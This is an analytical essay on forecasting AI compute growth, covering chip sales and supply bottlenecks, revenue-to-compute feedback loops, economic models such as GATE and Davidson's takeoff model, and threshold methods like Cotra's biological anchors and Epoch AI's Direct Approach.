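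A single quarter can also mislead in the other direction. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, because it shipped about 65% more chips and the chips were faster.

The method is to estimate how many chips of each type companies sold and multiply each count by the chip's peak speed at 8 bits. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists the evidence for the counts, including earnings reports, company statements, analysts' estimates and press coverage. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, whose chips totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026.

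These counts still depend on prices. Companies report revenue for a whole division, so Epoch AI assumes a mix of products and divides the revenue by an estimated selling price. If the estimated price is 10% too high, the count will be about 9% too low. A constant percentage error doesn't affect the growth rate, but the error is likely to change when a company is selling two generations of chips at once.

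Packaging capacity offers a more independent check. Packaging means joining a processor to its memory on a shared base, and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC does most of it for AI chips. Trade press estimates put TSMC's capacity at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a month at the end of 2025, a rise of about 1.9x. If the total computing power of chips sold grows 2.5x a year and computing power per unit of chip area grows 1.35x, chip area should grow 1.85x. The two growth rates are close, which suggests that 2.5x is about right and that Dean's 1.65x for area was too low.

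### Packaging, memory, factories and power

In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor), but only about 12% of the most advanced processor production. AI companies could therefore get more processors by outbidding phone and PC makers, but had to wait for suppliers to expand production of memory and packaging.

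According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the main bottleneck was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and then memory. The memory shortage will probably last through 2027. All three large suppliers have effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix.

The four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Average annual packaging capacity only roughly doubled, so components probably became more expensive per unit of chip area. Part of that rise is because newer chips carry more memory, but the 1.55x agreement requires costs to fall.

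Processor factories are likely to become the next limit. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that factories can easily switch to new chip designs, which let AI companies take over existing capacity. They can do this only until none is left. Dean assumes that advanced factories expand about 15% a year. At that rate, if AI's wafer use grows 1.65x a year from 12% of output in 2025, it will reach half of output in 2029 and all of it in early 2031. Phone makers would resist long before then, and Dean expects growth in chip production to fall to about 1.25x a year after 2027.

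Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about European AI policy, relies on newer work that the AI Futures Project has not yet published. It puts the growth of world AI compute at 3.4x a year historically, about 2.2x now and 1.25x by 2031. The main cause of the slowdown is a shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. About 700 of these machines should exist by 2031. In theory, the chips they could make between 2026 and 2031 would draw 780–870 GW. Half of that capacity would yield 390–430 GW of AI chips, and the forecast is for about 370 GW, up from roughly 30 GW at the start of 2026.

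Power has not yet stopped the largest sites from growing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (2.3x a year). The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months (3.3x a year), helped by chips that do more work per watt. These records come from satellite images and building permits, so they are an independent check on the sales data. World totals for AI power are not independent, because Epoch AI calculates them by multiplying the number of chips sold by each chip's rated power.

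### Longer waits for larger clusters

A cluster can arrive late even if no input runs out. Epoch AI argues that investors will increase spending in roughly tenfold steps and wait to see what each step earns before paying for the next. Each step also takes longer to build than the one before because it requires bigger projects.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
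| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the lead time. In 2025, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, and the amount was growing 2.2x a year, a rate at which a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. If the next tenfold increase takes one year longer than that and the one after it takes two years longer, growth falls to 1.8x a year and then to 1.6x. On this simple calculation, a trillion-dollar cluster arrives in 2033, instead of around 2030 on the old trend. Epoch AI's own adjustment adds more delay and puts it around 2035.

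The size of the effect is very uncertain. Epoch AI puts the extra wait per step at about a year in one passage and eight months in another, and says it could be four months. At four months, growth would slow only to 2.0x and then 1.9x.

The argument also depends on investors waiting for results, but so far they haven't waited much. OpenAI's compute spending is set to triple in 2026, and cloud companies have signed purchase commitments worth several years of capex. The largest data centres now go from empty land to operation in under two years, faster than the table suggests. But chip factories are harder to build quickly, and developers will need new ones when they can no longer take capacity from phone chips. I therefore expect lead times to affect growth mostly after 2028.

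Epoch AI has also studied whether scaling can continue until 2030. Epoch AI (2026) summarises its report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, as finding that each potential bottleneck it examined is likely to be surmountable. This can be true even if the lead-time argument is right, because a company can overcome a power shortage by building its own plant and still get the power two years late.

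The newest evidence on delayed data centres is thin. Hynexly, an anonymous site about technology stocks, cites an S&P Global count of 20 delayed or cancelled projects in the United States and elsewhere. It treats them as a risk to the timing of chip sales, not as a sign that the build-out has failed.

A count like this combines delayed projects with cancelled ones and doesn't measure the share of planned capacity affected. Microsoft's $5 billion cut to its 2026 capital spending, which it blamed on late suppliers, is stronger evidence, but the amount is small.

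A delay matters less than a cancellation. If every site opened six months late while capacity was growing 2.5x a year, the world would have 37% less compute at any given date, but growth would continue at the same rate unless the delays kept getting longer.

### Checking one method against the other

For the industry as a whole, the growth of spending multiplied by the growth of price-performance should equal the growth of computing power sold.

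In the third quarter of 2026, capex at the four largest spenders was 84% higher than a year earlier, and Nvidia's revenue had doubled. If the computing power of chips sold grew 2.5x in that time, price-performance grew between 2.5 ÷ 2 = 1.25x and 2.5 ÷ 1.84 = 1.36x. Epoch AI measured 1.49x for 2023 to 2025. So compute was probably still getting cheaper in 2026, but more slowly, as expected when memory prices are rising. The evidence is weak because the chip counts rest partly on assumed prices and capex includes buildings. Counts of packaging wafers or memory shipments for 2026 would be better evidence.

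If a developer's compute grows faster than the industry's, its share rises. The capacity of the largest single site has grown 3.3x a year and chip sales 2.5x, so the site's capacity relative to chip sales has grown about 1.3x a year. A forecast that extends the 3.3x growth rate assumes that this concentration will continue, and should include the share it implies for the final year.

The physical method can also show whether a budget is too large for the chips available. Nesov's plans pass this test. He expects a leading company to have 28 GW at the end of 2029. That would be at most 18% of the world total at that point, if world capacity is on course to reach the 370 GW given in Europe 2031.

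Capex growth of 70% a year doesn't pass this test. It would bring spending by the four largest firms to $6.1 trillion in 2030, enough for about 113 GW of new sites at the $54 billion per gigawatt used earlier for post-Blackwell chips. But if world capacity grows only 1.25x in the year it reaches 370 GW, it rises by 74 GW. For the firms to spend the full amount, the price of a gigawatt would have to rise by about half. If chips make up 44% of the cost and account for the whole increase, their price would more than double, and a 75% gross margin would become 89%. Buyers would probably cut their budgets or find other suppliers rather than pay that much, so a forecaster who keeps the 70% growth needs to explain where the extra factories will come from.

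## Models in which AI revenue pays for the next round of compute

How much companies can spend on compute in 2030 depends partly on how well the models of 2027 and 2028 sell. Better models earn more, and that revenue, or money from investors who hope for it, pays for more compute. Company plans are a good guide to spending for the next year or two, but a longer-range forecast that treats spending as independent of capability will be too high if the models disappoint customers and too low if they take over large parts of the economy.

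### The loop in equations

For a single developer, the loop has four steps each year:

- research compute budget = share of revenue left for it × revenue + outside finance, or B = (m − o)R + F
- growth of effective compute = growth of the budget × growth of price-performance × algorithmic progress, or G = (B ÷ last year's B) × p × a
- gain in capability, in ECI points = k × ln G
- next year's revenue = this year's revenue × e^(h × gain in capability)

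Here m is the developer's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the compute that serves customers. Salaries, sales and other costs take a further share, o. The constants k and h measure how strongly capability responds to effective compute and revenue to capability. The last two steps combine into

next year's revenue = this year's revenue × G^b, with b = h × k.

The exponent b is an elasticity: a 1% rise in effective compute raises revenue by about b%.

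Suppose that chips and algorithms stop improving, outside funding stops, and the developer always spends the same share of its revenue on research compute. If b is 1, revenue that doubled last year doubles again this year. If b is 0.5, annual growth falls from 2x to 1.41x, then to 1.19x, and keeps falling toward 1x, or no growth. If b is above 1, growth speeds up every year. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) extend this test to several simultaneous loops by multiplying the elasticities around each loop and combining the results. They call growth "self-sustaining acceleration" if it speeds up without any increase in outside inputs.

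In practice chips and algorithms improve, so revenue can keep growing even if b is below 1. Its annual growth then settles at a factor of (p × a)^(b/(1 − b)), which is 3.5 when p = 1.4, a = 2.5 and b = 0.5.

The next table follows an invented company with those values for three years. It has a gross margin of 60% and other costs of 20% of revenue, and it receives $6 billion a year in outside finance. Its research compute budget was $5 billion in the year before the first one shown.

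| Year | Revenue | Research compute paid from revenue | Research compute budget | Growth of effective compute | Growth of revenue into the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $10.0 billion | 7.0x | 2.6x |
| 2 | $26.5 billion | $10.6 billion | $16.6 billion | 5.8x | 2.4x |
| 3 | $63.7 billion | $25.5 billion | $31.5 billion | 6.6x | 2.6x |

Outside finance pays for 60% of the research compute in the first year and 19% in the third. Revenue in the fourth year is $164 billion.

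### What a lower margin does to the loop

| Change to the example | Research compute budget in year 3 | Revenue in year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $31.5 billion | $164 billion |
| Gross margin of 45% | $19.6 billion | $130 billion |
| Outside finance stops after year 1 | $20.4 billion | $132 billion |
| No outside finance at all | $16.2 billion | $118 billion |

Lowering the margin from 60% to 45% cuts the share of revenue left for research compute from 40% to 25%. By the third year the budget is 38% smaller, about the same loss as if investors had left after the first year.

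If the margin stays at 45%, the company is smaller at every date, but its growth still settles at 3.5x a year because b is below 1. If the margin kept falling, so that the share of revenue left for research compute shrank by a fifth every year, growth would settle at 2.8x.

Chip makers' margins affect this loop in two ways. Suppose lower chip margins make compute 20% cheaper, and compute is the whole cost of serving customers. Serving then takes 32% of revenue instead of 40%, which raises the share left for research compute from 40% to 48%. Each dollar also buys 1.25 times as much compute, so the same revenue buys 1.5 times as much research compute. If competition forces the developer to pass the saving on serving to customers, the developer's margin returns to 60% and the same revenue buys only 1.25 times as much research compute.

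A developer's gross margin also depends on how it accounts for the compute used by free users. Suppose a company earns $10 billion and spends $3 billion on compute for paying customers and $2 billion on compute for free users. Its margin is 50% if it counts the free users' compute as a cost of sales, and 70% if it counts it as marketing. The money left for research is the same either way, so a forecaster who uses the 70% figure has to subtract the $2 billion separately.

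A company can also have a high gross margin and still make large losses, because research can use so much of its compute, as it does at Anthropic. OpenAI's forecasts of its revenue and cash burn in 2027 imply that it plans to spend about $145 billion that year, and that new funding or savings would pay for about 28% of it. If its compute spending grows at the constant rate implied by its July projection, compute would cost about $83 billion that year, or 79% of revenue.

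For now, compute depends heavily on what investors expect. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment pays for most of the spending at AI labs. They suggest measuring how much more money a developer can raise, and at what cost, when its models improve. This measure would reflect both revenue and investors' expectations, but they list it among the data researchers still need.

### Investors who wait for a trigger

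Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, simulated a version of the loop in which investors react to what AI can do. He used it to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Investors in the simulation "wake up" when AI can automate about 6% of these tasks, and investment in AI then speeds up.

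The simulation starts from assumptions about how much effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task, and how much less it takes for AI that can do 20% of them. Spending, hardware progress and software progress then determine how much effective compute developers have, and so which tasks AI can do.

The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe a feedback loop in which better AI automates more tasks, which has more economic impact and attracts more investment. In this loop, automation also speeds up hardware progress, which makes compute cheaper.

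Davidson's model estimates how much AI speeds up research by splitting hardware and software research into many tasks. In the simplest case, AI does 20% of the tasks at negligible cost and people move to the other 80%, so research goes 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. If AI does 80% of the tasks, research goes five times as fast. The speedup is smaller in the full model, because AI needs compute to do the work and each further improvement takes more research than the last.

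Davidson estimated that going from automating 20% of tasks to automating 100% would take about three years. The feedback from automation shortens this period. For example, if automating all tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20%, developers would need four years to close the gap with effective compute growing 10x a year, but 2.7 years if automation raised growth to 30x a year.

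The trigger is hard to check against events, because nobody regularly measures what share of tasks AI could readily automate. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years, which suggests that the wake-up has yet to come. Investment surged anyway, so investors seem to be acting on what they expect AI to do, and a model in which they wait for results will start the boom too late.

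### Investors who look ahead

The technical paper *GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, also called GATE. In the model, an imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, computing hardware, hardware and software research, and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner chooses the path that maximizes the value of people's consumption over time, and in the default version knows in advance how much compute will be needed for automation.

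Research improves hardware according to the formula

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ,

where H is the computation that a dollar of hardware provides, I is spending on hardware research, and θ, φ and λ are constants. Software follows an equation of the same form. If φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder.

This can be used to calculate how price-performance changes when research budgets level off, which Nesov and his critics could only guess at. Price-performance grows at a constant rate only if I^λ rises as fast as H^φ. If φ is twice λ, sustaining growth of 1.4x a year requires research spending to grow 1.4² = 1.96x a year. If spending stays flat and φ is 1, the growth rate halves each time price-performance doubles.

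The formula treats hardware and software alike, but better software makes every chip already in use more productive, while better hardware helps only when someone buys new chips. GATE also raises the cost of each unit of compute when buying is very fast, to represent shortages in the supply chain.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the planner's best investment in AI for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is about 25 times Epoch AI's estimate of actual AI capex for 2026. The planner spends early because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward by even one year could be worth tens of trillions of dollars.

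Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025), reports that economic growth during automation reaches 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. In the default run, growth is already 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

Two changes to the model were meant to make the planner more cautious. The first, assuming that AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, barely changed the initial investment. The second added a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together, the two changes lowered the initial investment from 24% to about 15% of world output, which is still many times what companies spend.

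Potlogea and Ho can't identify the main reason for the remaining gap. They suggest several possible reasons, including expected regulation and taxes, the difficulty of automating physical work, and investors who know something the model leaves out. They still think the result is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, before counting any harm AI might do.

The result is weak evidence for that, because GATE's planner doesn't have to borrow. The model has no lenders, competing firms, wages or interest rates. It also has no market prices, so it can't represent chip makers' profits. In the model, the extra cost of a rush to buy compute is a loss to the whole economy, whereas in reality much of it would go to chip makers and their suppliers. Epoch AI advises against reading the results as precise predictions. The model is more useful for finding which assumptions matter, such as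 investors' doubts about how far automation can go, than for forecasting a budget.

### The most profitable training budget

A company cares about its own profit, not about everyone's consumption. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, work out how much a developer with no competitors should spend on training a language model. In their model, each customer will pay only if the model is good enough for their purposes. Quality rises with the model's size (n, the number of parameters) and with its training data (d, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words). The developer's profit is

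price × tokens sold − (6nd + 2n × tokens sold) ÷ E,

where E is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. Training takes 6nd FLOP, and producing each token for a customer takes 2n. A larger model is more attractive to customers, but costs more to train and to run. As compute gets cheaper, the most profitable model gets larger.

Hao and Merrill derive upper limits on how fast the most profitable training budget can grow, assuming that FLOP per dollar grows 1.37x a year and that algorithms improve 3x a year. The limits depend on how quickly the gains from quality shrink. In their most favourable case, the price customers will pay rises in proportion to quality, while in their default case it rises only with the logarithm of quality.

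| | Price rises with the logarithm of quality | Price rises in proportion to quality |
|---|---|---|
| Compute gets cheaper by 1.37x a year | 4.11x | 7.59x |
| Compute stops getting cheaper | 3x | 4.66x |

In the default case, the limit is simply 1.37 × 3 = 4.11. (For the right-hand column, their formula with their stated inputs actually gives 8.6x and 4.8x, but this doesn't affect the conclusions.)

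Hao and Merrill compare these limits with the 5x yearly growth in training compute and conclude that, in the default case, training is growing too fast to be profitable. But the limits apply to growth in spending, while the 5x is growth in FLOP. If the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.37 each year, 5x as much compute costs 5 ÷ 1.37 = 3.65x as many dollars, which is below the limit of 4.11x. So the comparison doesn't show that current growth is too fast.

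The conclusion about stalled hardware still holds after this correction. If compute stops getting cheaper, buying 5x as much costs 5x as many dollars, which is above the limit in both cases. On the most profitable path, training compute would then grow no more than 3x to 4.8x a year, entirely because of better algorithms.

Growth below a limit isn't necessarily profitable, since the optimum may be much lower. The model also counts only the final training run and the cost of serving customers, leaving out experiments, which take up most of the research compute at real companies. Competition could reduce spending by lowering prices, or increase it by forcing developers to train larger models to keep their customers.

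Cheaper compute doesn't always lead to more spending. If a developer runs out of training data, a larger model is no longer worth its cost, and the best training budget falls as compute gets cheaper. If price-performance improved 1.4x a year, that budget would fall by 29% a year. Forecasters who expect a shortage of data shouldn't assume that developers will reinvest what they save on chips.

### Which elasticities are known

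Cunningham and colleagues set out to measure the links in the revenue loop. They also include a second loop, in which better AI does more of the research that improves algorithms. The table summarises the evidence they collected.

| Link | Estimate | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort to algorithmic progress | Elasticity of about 1 | Rough, because both have grown about 3x a year |
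| Effective compute to capability | 15 ECI points per tenfold increase | The best-measured link |
| Capability to research effort | Perhaps 9% per ECI point | Almost no direct evidence |
| Capability to economic output | None | Surveys show little effect so far |
| Capability to a developer's budget | None | Revenue has grown about 3x a year, but investors pay for most spending |
| Compute for experiments to algorithmic progress | None | One inconclusive study |
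| Compute for AI researchers to algorithmic progress | None | Developers publish almost nothing about this spending |

Cunningham and colleagues multiply the first three links to get the strength of the loop through AI research. An increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of effective compute brings 6.5 ECI points, so the loop exceeds the threshold of 1 if each point adds more than 1 ÷ 6.5 = 15% to research effort. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points, which is a gain of 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, but even 9% gives a loop strength of about 0.56, which is below the threshold. They expect the gain per point to rise, so the loop could still pass the threshold in the near future.

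Their calculation leaves out the feedback loop through revenue, which they expect to be slower. Including it requires estimating how much revenue each ECI point brings in.

### Revenue as a sign of capability

Forecasters can also treat revenue as evidence of how capable AI has become. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* included a simple extrapolation of this kind. The leading AI companies together earned about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1x a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, after ln 5,000 / ln 4.1 = 6.0 years, around the end of 2031.

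The date depends mostly on the growth rate. Revenue would reach $100 trillion in late 2033 if it grew 3x a year, and in early 2038 if it grew 2x a year. Lowering the target to $10 trillion brings the original date forward by only 1.6 years. The AI Futures Project gave the method some weight but cautioned that earlier fast-growing technology industries all levelled off, and that it is unclear how much revenue would indicate that AI can do most human work.

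By August 2026, the group had linked revenue to capability instead of the calendar. It fitted an exponential curve to the revenue of the leading developer, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points:

future revenue = current revenue × 10^(gain in ECI ÷ 15).

This formula lowers the revenue forecast if data-centre construction slows and capability grows more slowly. At capability's recent pace of 14 points a year, it gives revenue growth of 8.6x a year. The group expected growth to slow and used 5x to 7x as its central estimates. It also acknowledged that revenue can grow for other reasons, such as higher margins or a larger share of compute going to customers.

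Combining this curve with the estimate from Cunningham and colleagues puts b at about 1, the level at which the loop sustains itself. Ten times as much effective compute brings 15 ECI points, and 15 points bring ten times as much revenue. But the curve describes whichever developer is ahead. The combined revenue of the leading companies grew 4.1x a year. At 14 points a year, that is a tenfold rise for every 23 points, so b is about 0.65.

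Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition in which the strengths of the two loops are added together. Even with the lower figure for revenue, the total is 0.56 + 0.65 = 1.2, enough for growth to speed up by itself. I wouldn't put much weight on this sum. AI revenue would probably have grown even if the models had stopped improving, because many businesses were still starting to use them. If half of the growth in the logarithm of revenue came from these new customers, b would fall to about 0.33 and the total to 0.89. The sum also holds only if developers can buy more compute without raising its price. One company may be able to do that, but all of them can't at once when chip factories are full.

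Competition further weakens the link between revenue and capability. The price of a given level of AI performance falls so fast that a developer can charge high prices only while it stays ahead. Suppose rivals catch up, forcing it to halve its prices, and customers use its models 50% more in response. Its revenue falls by a quarter even though its models are as good as before. A forecaster who relies on revenue would conclude that capability had declined. Customers may also keep most of the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which the value of chatbots to their users was much larger than the companies' revenue.

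Deals in which suppliers finance their own customers break a different link, the one between revenue and compute. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. The developer gets $10 billion of compute even though its own customers have paid nothing. At a 75% gross margin, the chips cost $2.5 billion to produce, so a chip maker with spare capacity gets a $10 billion stake for $2.5 billion. During a shortage, it gives up $10 billion of sales to other customers, which makes the deal much less attractive.

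Such deals are therefore most tempting when demand is weak and margins are still high. They could keep compute growing for a while after revenue falls short, so a model in which revenue is the only source of funding for compute would forecast the slowdown too early. The chip maker's sales would also overstate what final users are willing to pay for AI. To avoid these errors, a forecaster can include supplier finance under F in the budget equation, with its own end date, and estimate b only from revenue from customers outside the industry.

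## From compute to a date: forecasting when a capability threshold is reached

People who forecast compute usually want to know when AI will be able to do something in particular, such as automate scientific research. The standard method is to choose a compute threshold for that ability, project how much effective compute the best-funded developer will have each year, and find the year in which supply overtakes the threshold. By the growth formula given earlier, a developer whose effective compute is C₀ today and grows by a factor of g each year reaches a threshold T after

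t = ln(T / C₀) / ln g years.

Spending and price-performance determine part of g. The rest is algorithmic progress, whose estimates vary widely.

A compute threshold is meaningful only if the forecaster states which year's algorithms it assumes. Cotra's 2020 report gives the FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms, and a later model from Epoch AI uses 2023 algorithms. If algorithms improve 3x a year, confusing the two base years causes a 27-fold error in the threshold.

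### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a single model whose copies would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had trained anything close to that, so she used the brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough. But there are several ways to count the computation that went into a brain, and she based an estimate, called an anchor, on each.

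The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain does from birth to age 32. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and 32 years is about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. That was ten times the training compute of AlphaStar, a 2019 system that plays the video game StarCraft II. Cotra thought this was far too low, partly because engineered things tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, and raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP. The evolution anchor is the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed about 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each with the brainpower of a nematode worm, and got 10⁴¹ FLOP.

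Three further anchors use the brain only to set the size of the model and take everything else from machine learning:

- Cotra raised the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to 10¹⁶, because 2020 algorithms were probably less efficient than the brain. As a rough check, AlphaStar used about as much computation as a bee's brain and seemed about as sophisticated as a bee.
- At the ratio of parameters to computation typical of neural networks, such a model has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
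- Scaling laws suggested that a model this size needs about 10¹³ data points.
- Each data point lasts H seconds, so training takes 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ × H = 10²⁹ × H FLOP. Cotra's full calculation, which used ranges instead of single values, centred on 10³⁰ × H.

H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. The horizon is very short for a model trained to predict the next word, but might be months for one trained to run research projects. Cotra considered horizons from one second to 32 years and grouped them into short, medium and long.

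The genome anchor assumes the same processing speed and a long horizon, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Algorithms halve it every | Most that algorithms can save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100x |
| Short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 15% | 3 × 10³¹ | 3 years | 100x |
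| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000x |
| Medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000x |
| Long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 20% | 3 × 10³⁷ | 2 years | 10,000x |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000x |

The weights come from Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report. They add up to 90%, and the other 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. Some summaries swap the weights of the short and long horizons, and published medians differ from a few of those given here by a factor of about three. Neither discrepancy matters much because the medians span 13 orders of magnitude. Ajeya Cotra warned when she released the draft that the numbers were "very much in flux".

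### From six requirements to a probability

On the supply side, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. Cotra assumed that this amount would double every 2.5 years until it had grown a millionfold, and that spending on one training run would follow the path described earlier, from $1 billion in 2025 to a cap of 1% of GDP. For 2050, this gives:

- FLOP per dollar: 10¹⁷ × 2¹² = 4.1 × 10²⁰
- Spending: doubling every two years would take it to $5.8 trillion, so the cap applies. If US GDP grows 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020, 1% of it is $510 billion.
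- Supply: 4.1 × 10²⁰ × 5.1 × 10¹¹ ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP

By then, better algorithms have cut the medium-horizon requirement to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, about a seventh of the supply. The true requirement could still exceed the supply, because 3 × 10³¹ is only the middle of a wide distribution. The next table is a simplified reconstruction of the calculation. It replaces Cotra's smoothly levelling curves with hard limits and assumes a bell curve of uncertainty around each anchor, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude (an invented value).

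| Anchor | Requirement in 2050 (FLOP) | Chance that supply is enough | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁶ | 98% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 3 × 10²⁹ | 83% | 12% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³⁰ | 73% | 7% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³¹ | 61% | 18% |
| Long horizon | 3 × 10³³ | 35% | 7% |
| Evolution | 3 × 10³⁶ | 8% | 1% |
| Total | | | 51% |

The same calculation gives a probability of 8% by 2030 and 75% by 2100. Cotra's full model gave 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, so the simplified version is close. The probability of reaching the threshold in a single year is the increase in the cumulative probability since the year before, which averages about two percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050.

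Cotra's model put the median date for having enough compute for transformative AI in 2052. Transformative AI itself could arrive later because of regulation or a lack of training data, or earlier because someone finds a cheaper method. She guessed that these effects roughly cancel out for the median and rounded it to 2050. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, since there is little time to find cheaper methods, and too low for late dates. She considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

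### A requirement from scaling laws

Barnett and Besiroglu's Direct Approach (2023) starts from the idea that if expert judges can't tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model can do the scientists' work, or at least the part that ends up in writing. It then uses scaling laws, rather than comparisons with the brain, to estimate how much compute it takes to get that close to human text.

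The version that Epoch AI turned into a forecasting model uses the law

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The excess, L − E, measures how much evidence each token gives, on average, that a machine wrote the text. An ideal judge would add up this evidence until it was conclusive.

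Epoch AI's central guess is that a model is good enough when a human judge needs about 21,000 tokens, roughly the length of four papers, to tell its text from a human's. It also guesses that human judges need 53 times as many tokens as an ideal judge, who would therefore need about 400. A judge needs ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units of evidence to be 90% sure, so the model's excess error can be at most 2.2 / 400 = 0.0055 per token. With Epoch AI's central values for the scaling law, the model that meets this limit with the least training compute has N = 9 × 10¹⁴ parameters and trains on D = 2 × 10¹⁸ tokens, far more text than the internet holds. Training it takes about 6 × N × D ≈ 10³⁴ FLOP.

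That number is extremely sensitive to the guesses behind it. Under this scaling law, the excess error falls with only the 0.154th power of compute (αβ / (α + β), with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), so the compute requirement rises with about the 6.5th power of the number of tokens the judge needs. If fooling a judge for the length of a typical 5,600-token paper were enough, the requirement would drop to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, over 5,000 times less. Epoch AI's 80% range for the text length, from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, corresponds to a range of 13 orders of magnitude in compute, as wide as the spread of Cotra's medians. The estimates of the text length and the judges' slowness both come from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff.

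Epoch AI regards the result as a soft upper bound, because there may be ways to automate research that need less compute than imitating human text this closely. It therefore multiplies the requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, by five-sevenths. A requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP, for example, becomes about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch AI also assigns less probability to requirements that training runs had already met without producing transformative AI.

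The forecast combines this requirement with three inputs on the supply side:

- Investment starts at $61 million for the largest training run of 2023 and eventually levels off at a small share of world output, between 0.014% and 1.5%.
- Hardware provides 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2023 and improves with the general trend in chips, plus extra gains from specialised designs. Buyers replace chips every three years if hardware improves 30% a year, but keep them for 12 years if it stops improving.
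- Algorithms improve by about 2.5x a year, a rate measured in computer vision, adjusted for how well it carries over to transformative AI, with a limit on the total gain.

The simulation draws a value from each input's range, finds when effective compute passes the requirement, and repeats this many times. In the published results, transformative AI arrives by 2030 in 57% of the runs, by 2050 in 85% and by 2100 in 91%. The median year is 2029, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2025 and 2084.

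Epoch AI warns that these results only illustrate what extrapolating the trends implies, and aren't its overall views on when transformative AI will arrive. The write-up contains two growth rates for investment. In the main text, spending rises 146–246% a year, while the technical appendix centres on 63%, which matches an estimate that Epoch AI had since replaced. By 2030, the higher rate gives a budget about 60 times as large as the lower one does, before any limit applies.

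### When the growth rate matters more than the threshold

The median requirements in the two models aren't very far apart, given how uncertain both are. Their growth rates differ much more. In Cotra's model, spending grows 1.41x a year, price-performance 1.32x and algorithms 1.26x to 1.41x for most anchors, so effective compute grows by about 2.5x. The central values in Epoch AI's main text multiply to about 9x. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses Epoch AI's data to put actual growth at 10.7x a year, from 3.6x more compute and 3.0x better algorithms. (The essay gives 3.6x as the growth in effective compute that Cotra expected, but her own rates don't multiply to that.)

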